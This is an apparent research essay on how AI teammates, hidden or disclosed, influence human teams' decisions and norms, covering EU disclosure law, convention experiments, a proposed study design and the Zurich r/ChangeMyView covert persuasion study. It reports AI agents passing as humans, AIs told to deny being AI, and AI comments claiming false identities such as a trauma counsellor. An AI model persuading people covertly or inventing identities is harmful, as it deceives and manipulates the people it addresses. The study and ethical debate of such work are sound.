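Lee and Lee's dissenter faced one person and two other AIs, so the participant had no human ally. But in a team of two humans and one AI (2H+1AI), Bob would face both Kevin and Stuart, who can look to each other for support. Each may also hesitate to side with a machine while the other is reading.

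### Disclosure as a remedy

These experiments show that an AI can still influence people who know it is an AI. The specialists in Anthropic's experiment also knew they were working with an AI, and they chose its preferred option 86 per cent of the time.

These experiments are not enough to show how much influence disclosure removes. Mutzner and colleagues and Riva and colleagues labelled the same behaviour as human and as AI, but in one study people couldn't see what the labelled member did, and in the other there was no discussion. Lee and Lee had a dissenter whom people could see and argue with, but they never presented it as human. We have to guess what disclosure does in the most important case, a visible dissenter in a conversation with other people, from experiments that each lack part of it.

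Labeling a member as an AI can raise or lower its influence depending on the question, as the second view holds, but the measured effects are small. Much of the influence remains after disclosure, as the first view holds, though habit may not be the reason, since people can also follow an AI because it seems well informed. Disclosure will probably reduce Bob's influence somewhat if it has only an opinion about Friday, but may make little difference or even help if it can post the failed tests.

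Telling Kevin and Stuart that Bob is an AI corrects their mistake about who is on their team, even if Bob remains just as persuasive. They can then check Bob's claims differently, or ask the company to change its instructions. If Bob has too much influence, disclosure is an unreliable way to reduce it, and on technical questions could increase it. Riva and colleagues suggest that developers might gain by emphasising that an agent is an AI when the task is difficult and objective.

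### What the law requires people to be told

In the European Union, hiding that Bob is an AI would now usually be illegal. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers systems intended to interact directly with people. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, providers must design these systems so that people learn they are interacting with an AI.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that this date did not change. The EU did postpone a duty that is easily confused with this one, which is to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

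The EU's transparency rules make an exception when it is obvious that a system is an AI. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* describes the test as whether this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reports that the European Commission's July guidelines on the rules treat an internal workplace assistant as obviously an AI if the staff who use it have proper training and understand AI.

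That example would not cover an AI teammate like Bob, with a human name and instructions to make spelling mistakes. Yan and colleagues' participants correctly identified fewer than a third of such teammates, so nobody could reasonably call them obviously AI. A discreet hint would probably not be enough either, because Article 50 also requires the information to be clear and distinguishable. The guidelines are not binding, but Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, which discusses the May draft, notes that such guidelines matter considerably in practice.

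Heywood points out in *Article 50 EU AI Act*, an article on the same draft, that the duty falls on whoever provides the system. If Kevin and Stuart's employer bought Bob from a software company, the software company must build in the notice. An employer that developed Bob itself would presumably count as the provider.

The duty also does not cover everything a team might want to know. It requires telling Kevin and Stuart that Bob is an AI, but not that he has instructions to oppose every release or that two AI teammates run on the same model. Anthropic's specialists would not have learned from such a notice that their assistant had a preference to promote.

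The timing of disclosure could also matter. Addleshaw Goddard notes that people must receive the information no later than their first interaction with the system. The Heidelberg students received it before the quiz, and most did not mention it when they described the other players soon afterwards. A company could instead put "AI" beside Bob's name on every message, which would also inform colleagues who join the team later.

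## Whether a brief influence becomes a team norm

Yan and colleagues conclude that AI systems can "tacitly regulate collaborative norms". But they asked participants only once, after a ten-minute chat, how safe they had felt, and never followed up with them.

A low team safety rating after a brief chat shows that the chat was unpleasant, but it doesn't show that the team's norms have changed. Suppose Bob dismisses everything Stuart suggests in Monday's meeting, and Stuart rates the team as unsafe that afternoon. If Bob is away on Tuesday and Stuart speaks as freely as he did the week before, the norms haven't changed.

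The questionnaire partly measures something close to a norm. One item is whether the team often holds mistakes against people, so a low score partly reflects what a participant has come to expect. But an expectation is a norm only if members share it, and each participant answered alone. For teams of two humans and one AI (2H+1AI), researchers could use the existing data to check whether both humans' scores fell together. Teams of one human and two AIs (1H+2AI) had no second human to share the expectation.

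### What would show a norm

Suppose Bob has objected to every release date for three months, and the team now argues about each date before settling it. Three observations would show that the arguing has become a norm.

- Kevin and Stuart, asked separately, both expect somebody to object to the next date, and both think somebody should.
- When Dave, a new colleague, approves a date at once, Stuart writes "hang on, nobody has argued against it yet".
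- The company removes Bob, and the objections continue.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of norms in populations of AI agents, explains that researchers should measure expectations directly because agents can behave alike for different reasons, and their behaviour alone doesn't reveal which reason applies. The study measures both empirical expectations (what others will do) and normative ones (what others think one should do). It also deliberately disrupts the population to test whether a pattern that has settled is stable.

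Kevin and Stuart might argue about every date only because Bob starts the argument. If so, they would stop arguing when Bob left, and neither would miss it.

### A shared standard for a moving light

In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to move. Sherif (1935), in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, used this illusion to see whether people with nothing to measure against would develop a common standard. Nineteen people, each tested alone, estimated 100 times how many inches the light had moved. Each settled into a personal range, and their median estimates varied from 0.36 to 9.62 inches.

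Sherif then formed eight groups of two and eight groups of three. Half of the groups judged alone in the first session and together in the next three. In one of these groups, two members' median judgments were 6.84 inches apart when they judged alone and 0.08 inches apart by the last session together.

The other groups spent three sessions together, and then each member judged alone on a different day. These 20 people stayed close to the group's standard, and their medians moved by an average of only 0.29 inches. In the groups of three, members' medians were about half an inch apart on average when judging alone, compared with 2.3 inches for people who had never judged in a group.

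Sherif thought that a standard of this kind showed at least "the rudiments of the formation of a norm". The standard was shared and lasted outside the group. But nobody corrected anyone, and Sherif did not ask whether members thought the others ought to agree with them. Some of the persistence may also have been habit, because four people who only judged alone kept to their own standards over three sessions within a week.

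Only about a quarter of the group members said the others had influenced them, so a team could adopt a standard from Bob without noticing.

Sherif also concluded that groups influence people less if they have already formed a standard alone. His figures support this clearly for pairs. In their last session together, the medians of pairs who had started alone were 0.54 inches apart on average, compared with 0.12 for pairs who had started together. For groups of three, the difference was small (0.20 against 0.16). If the pattern holds for teams, Bob should influence a team's habits more by joining on its first day than by joining after Kevin and Stuart have each worked out how they like to do things.

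One of Sherif's groups followed a single member, who was president of his college fraternity and manager of the football team. In their first session, all three members most often reported, correctly, that the light had not moved. He had put a finger between his eye and the light and noticed that the light never crossed it. Before the next session, Sherif told the group not to move any part of their bodies, and all three then most often reported four inches of movement. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that one person can set a new group's standard without making it last.

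### Replacing the confederates one by one

Sherif's groups formed their own standards. In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell used the same kind of illusion to plant a standard in groups made up mainly of confederates. The confederates publicly reported exaggerated movement, and the real participants went along with them. Jacobs and Campbell then removed all the confederates.

The experimenters then replaced the confederates with new participants. Once no confederates were left, they replaced the longest-serving participants with newcomers. Each replacement counted as a generation. The exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last confederate had gone, so people who had never met a confederate were still giving inflated estimates and passing them on. The estimates then gradually shrank to what people would report without any such tradition.

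Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't preserve an arbitrary belief forever, because each newcomer's own impressions pull the group back a little. They inferred that traditions that last must have some value of their own. Similarly, Weick and Gilfillan later found that groups working on a task passed on an effective strategy faithfully for generations but soon abandoned a more complicated alternative.

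Arbitrary habits may last longer when people can't easily tell what works. In another experiment, people built towers one after another, learning from those before them. The experimenters measured some towers at once and others five minutes later, after testing their stability. The delay and the test made it harder to judge in advance whether a new design would do well. People in the delayed group kept more closely to their predecessors' designs, and their towers showed little sign of improving over the generations.

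Suppose Bob has persuaded the team to wait a week before every release. If faults in the payment page usually show up within an hour of a release, Kevin and Stuart will soon learn whether the extra week prevents any. But if the main harm from a bad release is that customers gradually leave, the team could keep waiting for years just because it always has.

Jacobs and Campbell's experiment is the strictest of these tests of whether a norm survives, because every member of the group was replaced. But a majority of confederates set the norm, in a group that had no earlier one. The experiment doesn't show that one dissenter can establish a norm, or that anyone can establish one in a team that already has its own.

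### Forty rounds with AI agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues studied how AI agents affect a convention while it is forming. Each group had 24 members, who all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the experimenters paired the members at random. Each partner wrote one English sentence describing the figure, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. More similar sentences earned more money, so members had an incentive to choose words that others would also use.

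The humans came from universities in China, and the agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can interpret images. Participants did not know whether their group contained any agents, how many there were or which partners they were. But they knew that a partner might be an AI, so the agents were less thoroughly hidden than Bob.

The researchers ran one group for each proportion of agents. They measured agreement as the average similarity between members' final descriptions, where 1 means identical.

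| Agents in the group | Humans | Final agreement | Who moved further towards the other side's wording | Pairs of members that were both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.70 | – | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly | 1% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | Humans | 10% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | Humans | 24% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 | Humans | 55% |

Three agents seem to have helped the humans agree, mostly by adopting the humans' wording. With 8 or 12 agents, neither side fully adapted to the other, and agreement fell. With 18, agreement recovered, but the group now described the figure as the agents did, using "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The group with three agents had settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit".

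The recovery at 75 per cent is partly arithmetic. The agents described the figure in similar ways from the first round, before they had seen anyone else's sentence. In the last group, more than half of the 276 pairs of members were two agents, and only 15 were two humans. The average would have been fairly high even if the six humans had ignored the agents. But the humans did not ignore them, since the humans' wording moved significantly further towards the agents' than the agents' moved towards theirs.

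Chen and colleagues also report that when 33.3 per cent of participants were agents, the agents already contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words. The researchers took the words that appeared in all of the last five rounds and counted who had used each one soon after it first appeared. They then adjusted for the number of humans and agents, so that 50 per cent would mean the average agent and the average human had contributed equally. At 60.7 per cent, the average agent made about one and a half times as many of these early uses as the average human. Without the adjustment, agents accounted for roughly 44 per cent of the early uses.

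The agents had less influence on ideas than on words. When the researchers grouped the descriptions by meaning, the agents' score in groups that were 33.3 per cent agents works out at only about 36 per cent, which is less than an equal contribution. Their score for ideas was higher than their score for words only in groups where at least half the members were agents.

Both scores record who used something early, but not who copied whom. Some humans would have written "triangle" without any help. The humans' shift towards the agents' wording is better evidence of the agents' influence.

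### Holding firm and reaching agreement

Chen and colleagues also tested something like Moscovici's consistency by running two more groups with eight agents each. In one, they told the agents to keep their wording as stable as possible and to borrow a partner's wording only if it matched their own interpretation. In the other, they told the agents to imitate their partners.

The persistent agents gained influence over content, as Moscovici would have predicted. The ratio of their score for ideas to their score for words was 1.30, compared with 0.60 for ordinary agents and 0.34 for imitating agents. The ratio can also rise because the score for words drops, so it doesn't measure exactly how much influence over ideas the persistent agents gained.

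However, the group with persistent agents ended with 9.6 per cent less agreement than the group with ordinary agents. Moscovici's slide experiments could not have shown this drawback, because his participants, unlike a team, did not have to agree on anything. If Bob never gives way, Kevin and Stuart may spend the whole chat on the payment page, as Bob wanted, and still have no decision on Friday.

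Using a weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accidentally tested the effect of inconsistency, because its wording varied from round to round. With eight such agents, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73. The humans apparently found it easier to agree with each other when the agents did not all favor the same wording. This resembles the 1969 result in which the inconsistent pair of confederates had hardly any effect.

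Chen and colleagues suggest that agents have the most influence if they adapt to others early on and hold firm later. This would fit Mugny's finding that flexible minorities usually win more open agreement than rigid ones. But Chen and colleagues did not test agents instructed to follow this pattern, so it remains a hypothesis.

The comparison with Moscovici also applies less well to a lone dissenter such as Bob, who can hold firm but has nobody else making the same case. The eight agents were consistent over time and, because they shared a model, with each other. A human who met several of them in a row heard what seemed to be separate people independently describing the same triangles.

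### Resistance to AI and the pull of the group

After the game, participants reviewed nine of their rounds. For each, they guessed whether the partner was a human or an AI, or said they were not sure, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description.

In the ratings, people were 0.46 points less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.67). Their willingness rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation closer the description was to what the whole group was saying. As agents became more numerous, their wording moved closer to the centre of the group, so this second effect would increasingly favour the agents.

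In the group with 18 agents, the resistance seemed to reverse, and people were more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to an AI, though that result comes from only six people. Participants in that group used the group's words but agreed less with the final description than participants in the group with three agents did, which looks more like compliance than conversion.

The group's influence fits the first view, and the resistance fits the second. Chen and colleagues argue that hiding which members are AIs removes a protection, because people can't resist an influence they don't recognise.

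The evidence for the resistance is weaker than the narrow confidence interval suggests. The 495 ratings came from 55 people, nine from each, but the analysis treats them as 495 independent answers. Participants judged the partner's identity and the description at the same time, so someone who disliked "an asymmetrical arrangement of triangles" may have decided for that reason that an AI wrote it. They also rated how willing they would be to adopt a description, which may differ from what they did during the game.

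Each condition had only one group, which is a larger problem. People in a group influence one another, so one early success with "rabbit" can change all the descriptions that follow. Two all-human groups might have differed as much as the groups in the table do. The rise at 12.5 per cent and the fall at 33.3 per cent therefore need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

The 33.3 per cent group also differs from a team of two humans and one AI, although the proportion is the same. It had eight agents who supported one another's wording, and its members met in changing pairs without seeing what the rest were writing. Kevin and Stuart read every message in their chat, always know which ones Bob wrote, and can discuss with each other what to call something.

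The experiment shows members sharing a way of speaking that they had a financial reason to keep, which limits it as a test of norms. Chen and colleagues asked participants in a questionnaire whether they had sensed a norm emerging, but did not analyse the answers in their main results. The agents also stayed until the last round, so the experiment can't show whether six humans would have gone back to the rabbit once the agents had left.

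### Overturning a norm that already exists

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether planted members can replace an established convention. A new convention has no defenders, so they let each group settle on one before the confederates tried to change it. They recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten if they didn't.

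Once a group had agreed on a name, the confederates all began typing a different one and continued until the game ended. Participants could not tell who the confederates were.

In five groups, fewer than 25 per cent were confederates. The few people who adopted the new name eventually went back to the old one, and only about 6 per cent of participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, between 25 and 31 per cent were confederates, and most participants switched to the new name. In one case, a group that switched had only one more confederate than a group that didn't.

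Centola and colleagues explain the threshold with a simple model in which people choose the name they have met most often in their last dozen or so encounters. The committed minority always uses the new name, and each convert makes that name more common and the next conversion more likely. If the minority is below the threshold, converts meet the old name so often that they go back to it.

Bob is a third of the triad, which seems more than enough. The model is even more favourable to Bob, because Kevin has only two partners and half of his encounters would be with Bob. But the researchers applied their model only to groups of 20 or more, and they stress that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. Their participants also could not discuss the change, whereas Kevin could write to Stuart, "Why does Bob keep calling it that? Let's stick with the old name."

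The experiment meets more of the criteria for a norm than most do. People tried to type the same name as their next partner, so their choices revealed what they expected others to do, and the ten-cent loss served as a crude form of correction. The confederates stayed to the end, so the experiment did not test whether the new name would survive without them. It probably would have survived in a group that had switched completely, since anyone who went back to the old name alone would have lost money.

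These hidden confederates were not AIs, and the comparable evidence on AI agents comes from groups without any people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which committed minorities changed the conventions of populations of AI agents. It also warns that such agents often behave inconsistently in social simulations, which makes them an unreliable guide to human groups.

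### After the AI has gone

Research has shown that unidentified AI agents can shape a convention while it is forming and while they are still present. But there appears to be no experiment in which hidden AI members overturned an established norm in a human team, or in which a norm they had shaped lasted after they left.

Some effects carry over for a few minutes. Riedl and colleagues' participants kept using words they had borrowed from ChatGPT, and Mutzner and colleagues' players took their cooperative habits into their next game. But both studies followed the same people into another task, and neither tested whether newcomers would pick up the habit.

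The best evidence that an AI's influence can survive its departure concerns a problem-solving strategy. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), people collected points by moving through a network of links. The best approach was to accept losses early, because doing so led to links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 participants in populations without machines discovered this approach.

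Another 15 populations began with five humans and three machine players, which had learned the best approach by practising on 1,000 networks. The next four generations each had eight humans and no machines. After two practice attempts alone, each newcomer saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Newcomers knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

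In nine of the 15 populations, people were still using the machines' strategy in the last generation, but in the other six it died out earlier. Populations that had started with machines outscored human-only ones by about 405 points in the first generation of learners, but by only about 229 in the last.

This experiment meets the requirement of survival, but the strategy that survived was not a norm. Nobody needed the others to use it or had a reason to object if they didn't. About 87 per cent of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer they could see, so they copied the strategy because it scored well. Jacobs and Campbell's exaggerated estimates had no such advantage, and they faded.

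If Bob gets the team to test the payment page before every release, and the test keeps catching faults, Kevin and Stuart will probably keep running it after Bob leaves and teach Dave to do the same. They would have less reason to keep up a habit of objecting to every release date, unless they had come to expect it of each other.

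## An experiment that would decide between the views

An experiment could separate the three views by having a human and an AI send the same dissenting messages in a group discussion and varying what the rest of the group believes about the writer. The views differ on what happens once teammates suspect or know that a dissenter is an AI. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. The table compares an AI dissenter with a human confederate who behaves the same way and whom everyone believes to be human.

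| View | Undetected AI | Suspected AI | Disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: a hidden AI acts like a confederate | Same influence | Nearly the same influence | Somewhat less influence |
| Second: influence depends on who people think is speaking | Same influence | Less influence on matters of opinion, perhaps more on technical facts | The same changes, but larger |
| Third: AI members change teams in other ways | Same effect | Same effect | Same effect |

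Defenders of the third view would expect no difference here. They attribute an AI's effects to its habits, such as writing half the messages, and an AI that behaves like a confederate lacks those habits. Testing their view would require an unscripted AI. The sceptic expects even the confederate to have little influence, which would leave little for suspicion or disclosure to reduce.

### The set-up

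Kevin and Stuart are ordinary participants, and Bob is the planted member. Kevin and Stuart each read a file about a fictional product, with test results and letters from customers, and privately mark on a 100-point scale whether to release it on Friday or wait. The software pairs participants who lean the same way, and Bob takes the other side as the lone dissenter.

Bob is a human confederate in half of the triads and an AI in the rest. Kevin and Stuart read that Bob is a person, read that Bob is an AI, or read nothing about what Bob is. Everyone has signed a consent form that mentions that teammates may be AIs, so participants who read nothing more have some reason to wonder whether Bob is one. Their results provide the evidence on suspicion.

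Bob either argues for the opposite position or stays neutral. When neutral, he writes just as often but only asks what the others think. The experiment needs a neutral Bob under every label, because an AI teammate might make people uncomfortable whatever it writes. This gives twelve conditions. In a thirteenth, an AI receives only a position to defend and otherwise writes freely, while Kevin and Stuart read that it is a person.

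In the other twelve, the human and the AI choose from the same bank of prepared messages, and the software posts each choice after a similar delay. These controls matter because length and speed can account for an entire difference between humans and AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had elite competitive debaters and AI systems try to change people's minds about British policies in one-to-one chats. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI that had beaten them, the AI shifted opinions by 4.1 percentage points more. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead fell to 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

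A field experiment shows how easily an unmatched comparison could mislead. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot slipped arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, into people's ordinary conversations. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single conversation that openly argued about the policy moved them by 0.36.

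That result doesn't establish that hidden influence is weak, because the stealth group saw much less about the policy. The sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the open one, and 40 per cent of the stealth group never came across it. Participants also knew throughout that they were using a chatbot, so the researchers had hidden only its aim. Bob can bring up the release more easily, because Kevin and Stuart have come to discuss it.

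### What each comparison would show

Triads with a human Bob best isolate the effect of believing that he is an AI. If Bob has less influence when Kevin and Stuart read that he is an AI, the label must be the cause, because no AI takes part. But the first view is also consistent with Bob losing up to about a quarter of his influence after disclosure, so a loss alone would not decide between the views.

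Testing the effect of suspicion separates the two views better. On matters of opinion, the first view predicts that people who read nothing about Bob will follow Bob as readily as people who read that Bob is a person, and the second predicts that they will follow Bob less readily.

Before the chat, Kevin and Stuart say whether they would trust an AI or a colleague more on the test results, and then on how customers will react. Their answers make the second view testable. If the label raises Bob's influence on the question where they trust an AI more and lowers it on the question where they trust a colleague more, the first view can't explain the result.

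Comparing a human Bob with an AI Bob under the same label mainly checks whether the two are well matched. If their effects differ even though they draw on the same messages, the AI may be choosing better moments to object. Testing the third view requires comparing an AI that writes freely with an AI limited to prepared messages, both presented as people. Defenders of this view would expect Kevin and Stuart to reply less to each other when the AI writes freely, even if their votes stayed the same. As with Clever Lamarr, a talkative human might have the same effect.

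The sceptic's claim can be tested without an AI. Bob can be played by a human whom everyone believes to be a person. If he changes no more minds when he dissents than when he is neutral, the sceptic is right about this task.

### What to measure

Kevin and Stuart state their positions publicly by voting in the chat. Each then marks the scale again in private and decides about a second product that Bob never mentioned. If their decisions on the second product shift but their votes do not, that would suggest conversion.

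To measure reasoning, the experimenters ask Kevin and Stuart, each working alone, to list every consideration for and against the release. Raters who don't know the condition count the sound points that nobody had made in the chat. They also score only Kevin and Stuart's messages in the discussion. In *Emergent Learner Agency*, only the humans commented on how the discussion was going, so counting such comments would be useful.

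Psychological safety should be measured with the scale that Yan and colleagues used, by the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson, so that the results are comparable. Participants should also rate whether Bob seemed to be trying to persuade them. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the stealth group agreed with a similar statement about the chatbot slightly more than the control group did (0.13 standard deviations), so even restrained persuasion was slightly noticeable. The question about who was an AI comes last, because it could change the other answers.

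A week later, Kevin and Stuart decide about another release with a new participant, Dave, in Bob's place. The experimenters record whether anyone argues against the first proposal before the team decides, since a habit that someone deliberately introduces to a group sometimes persists after that person leaves. Dropout will make this outcome the hardest to measure. In the eight-week experiment, 81 per cent of participants answered the final survey. At that rate, and if people drop out independently, both Kevin and Stuart will return in only about two thirds of triads.

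### How many people it would take

The largest drop in psychological safety that Yan and colleagues reported with one contrarian AI was 0.67 standard deviations. This figure can serve as a starting point, although it came from one task and a rude persona. If a dissenter whom people believe to be human lowers safety by that much compared with a neutral member, and the label "AI" halves the effect, the two effects differ by 0.67 − 0.335 = 0.335 standard deviations.

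This comparison involves four averages: dissenting and neutral, each under two labels. Each average adds its own sampling error, so the number of people needed per condition is

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.335² ≈ 280

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

Kevin and Stuart sit in the same chat, so their answers will resemble each other and give less information than answers from two strangers. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 0.2, to about 335. The table also includes two less convenient cases. The last row covers the case where 2 per cent of people change their vote with a neutral Bob and 17 per cent with a dissenting Bob they take for a person, which is near the top of what the human experiments suggest.

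| Effect of the dissenter, which the AI label halves | People per condition | Allowing for shared chats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 SD in psychological safety | 280 | 335 |
| 0.35 SD in psychological safety | 1,025 | 1,230 |
| 15 percentage points in votes | 370 | 445 |

Averaging over human and AI Bobs would halve the number of people needed in each condition. This is reasonable if a label changes a human Bob's influence as much as an AI Bob's, as it should when both use the same messages. The first case would then need 168 people (84 triads) per condition, or 2,184 across all thirteen. Human confederates would have to take part in 504 of the chats, or 84 hours at ten minutes each.

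Even in an experiment of this size, if the label appeared to make no difference, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.23 standard deviations either way, roughly a third of the original effect. The experiment could distinguish a halving of the effect from no change, but it could not reliably distinguish a halving from the loss of a quarter that the first view allows.

A sensible first step would be a pilot that compares a dissenting human Bob with a neutral one. About 154 people in each condition would be enough to detect an effect of 0.35. If the pilot showed no sign of an effect, the researchers should change the task before paying for the rest of the experiment.

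### The ChangeMyView experiment

The proposed experiment has to mislead some participants, because they can't react to an undetected AI if they know which member it is. According to Retraction Watch, the University of Zurich researchers gave a similar reason for their experiment on r/ChangeMyView, writing that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes three kinds of reply. Some came from models given only the post they were answering. Others came from models also given the poster's probable gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's earlier posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a model picked one in a knockout tournament, and the system published it, typically about 15 minutes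 later.

The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the others had since disappeared from the forum. The three kinds of reply earned deltas 17, 18 and 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for ordinary users' comments. According to the summary, no user raised the possibility that an AI had written the comments.

These figures don't show that a hidden AI is more persuasive than a person who writes the same thing. Ordinary users rarely draft 16 replies and post the best, and the team never labelled a comment as AI-written for comparison. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the released comments and found that the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, in 43 per cent and appealed to personal experience in 65 per cent. Users who awarded deltas may have been responding partly to who they thought was speaking,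 as the second view predicts.

The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI, and the researchers contacted the moderators only in March 2025, after the experiment had ended.

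The moderators told users in April in an announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They objected that the AI had posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. They also wrote that the committee had approved values-based arguments, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

The committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but the university at first said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit then announced formal legal demands, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. They did so because of an outcry over consent, not because anyone had shown that the numbers were wrong.

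Who was responsible remains in dispute. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. But the team's summary cites the university's ethical approval.

### Consent to being misled

The Reddit users did not know they were in an experiment. Kevin and Stuart can know they are in one without knowing what Bob is. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) recommends that consent forms normally state clearly that participants will interact with a language model. Researchers who withhold this need explicit approval from an ethics committee.

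Other researchers have found compromises. Yan and colleagues obtained consent without mentioning AI, explained the deception afterwards and reported no complaints. Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, describes its approach as "authorized deception", with consent beforehand and a full explanation at the end.

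For Kevin and Stuart, the form could state that teammates may be people or AIs, that some of what participants read about them may be false, and that the researchers will explain everything afterwards. This is more honest than saying nothing, but it will make some people doubt the labels. Suppose 28 per cent of those who read that Bob is a person think he is an AI, about the same share as misjudged human teammates in Yan and colleagues' experiment, and 10 per cent of those who read that he is an AI don't believe it. The labels would then change the beliefs of only 62 per cent of participants, and the experiment would need about 2.6 times as many people as it would if everyone believed them.

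In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists what she would check before allowing a study without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the intrusion. The researchers must also inform people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Anyone studying a community needs permission from whoever is responsible for it. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably meant the Reddit study was not low-risk.

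These checks are still useful even though the proposed experiment asks for consent. With a bank of prepared messages, an ethics committee can read nearly everything Bob could write and remove any invented trauma or profession. If Kevin asks whether Bob is an AI, both the human and the AI can give the same evasive answer, whereas Yan and colleagues' AIs had to deny it. The committee can't read the messages of the AI that writes freely in advance, so somebody should monitor its chats.

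The second session conflicts with Hurst's demand for a prompt explanation, because Kevin and Stuart would keep believing something false for a week. The researchers should tell the ethics committee in advance about the delay and immediately contact anyone who drops out. They should explain what Bob was and that his objections were assigned, so that Stuart doesn't leave thinking a stranger disliked his ideas. They should also correct anything untrue that Bob wrote. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) provides a model for this, since everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy had to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving.

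Running the experiment inside a real company would be harder to justify. A manager could give permission for the team, but Kevin and Stuart might not feel free to refuse, and afterwards they would have to keep working with colleagues whose messages they had learned to doubt.
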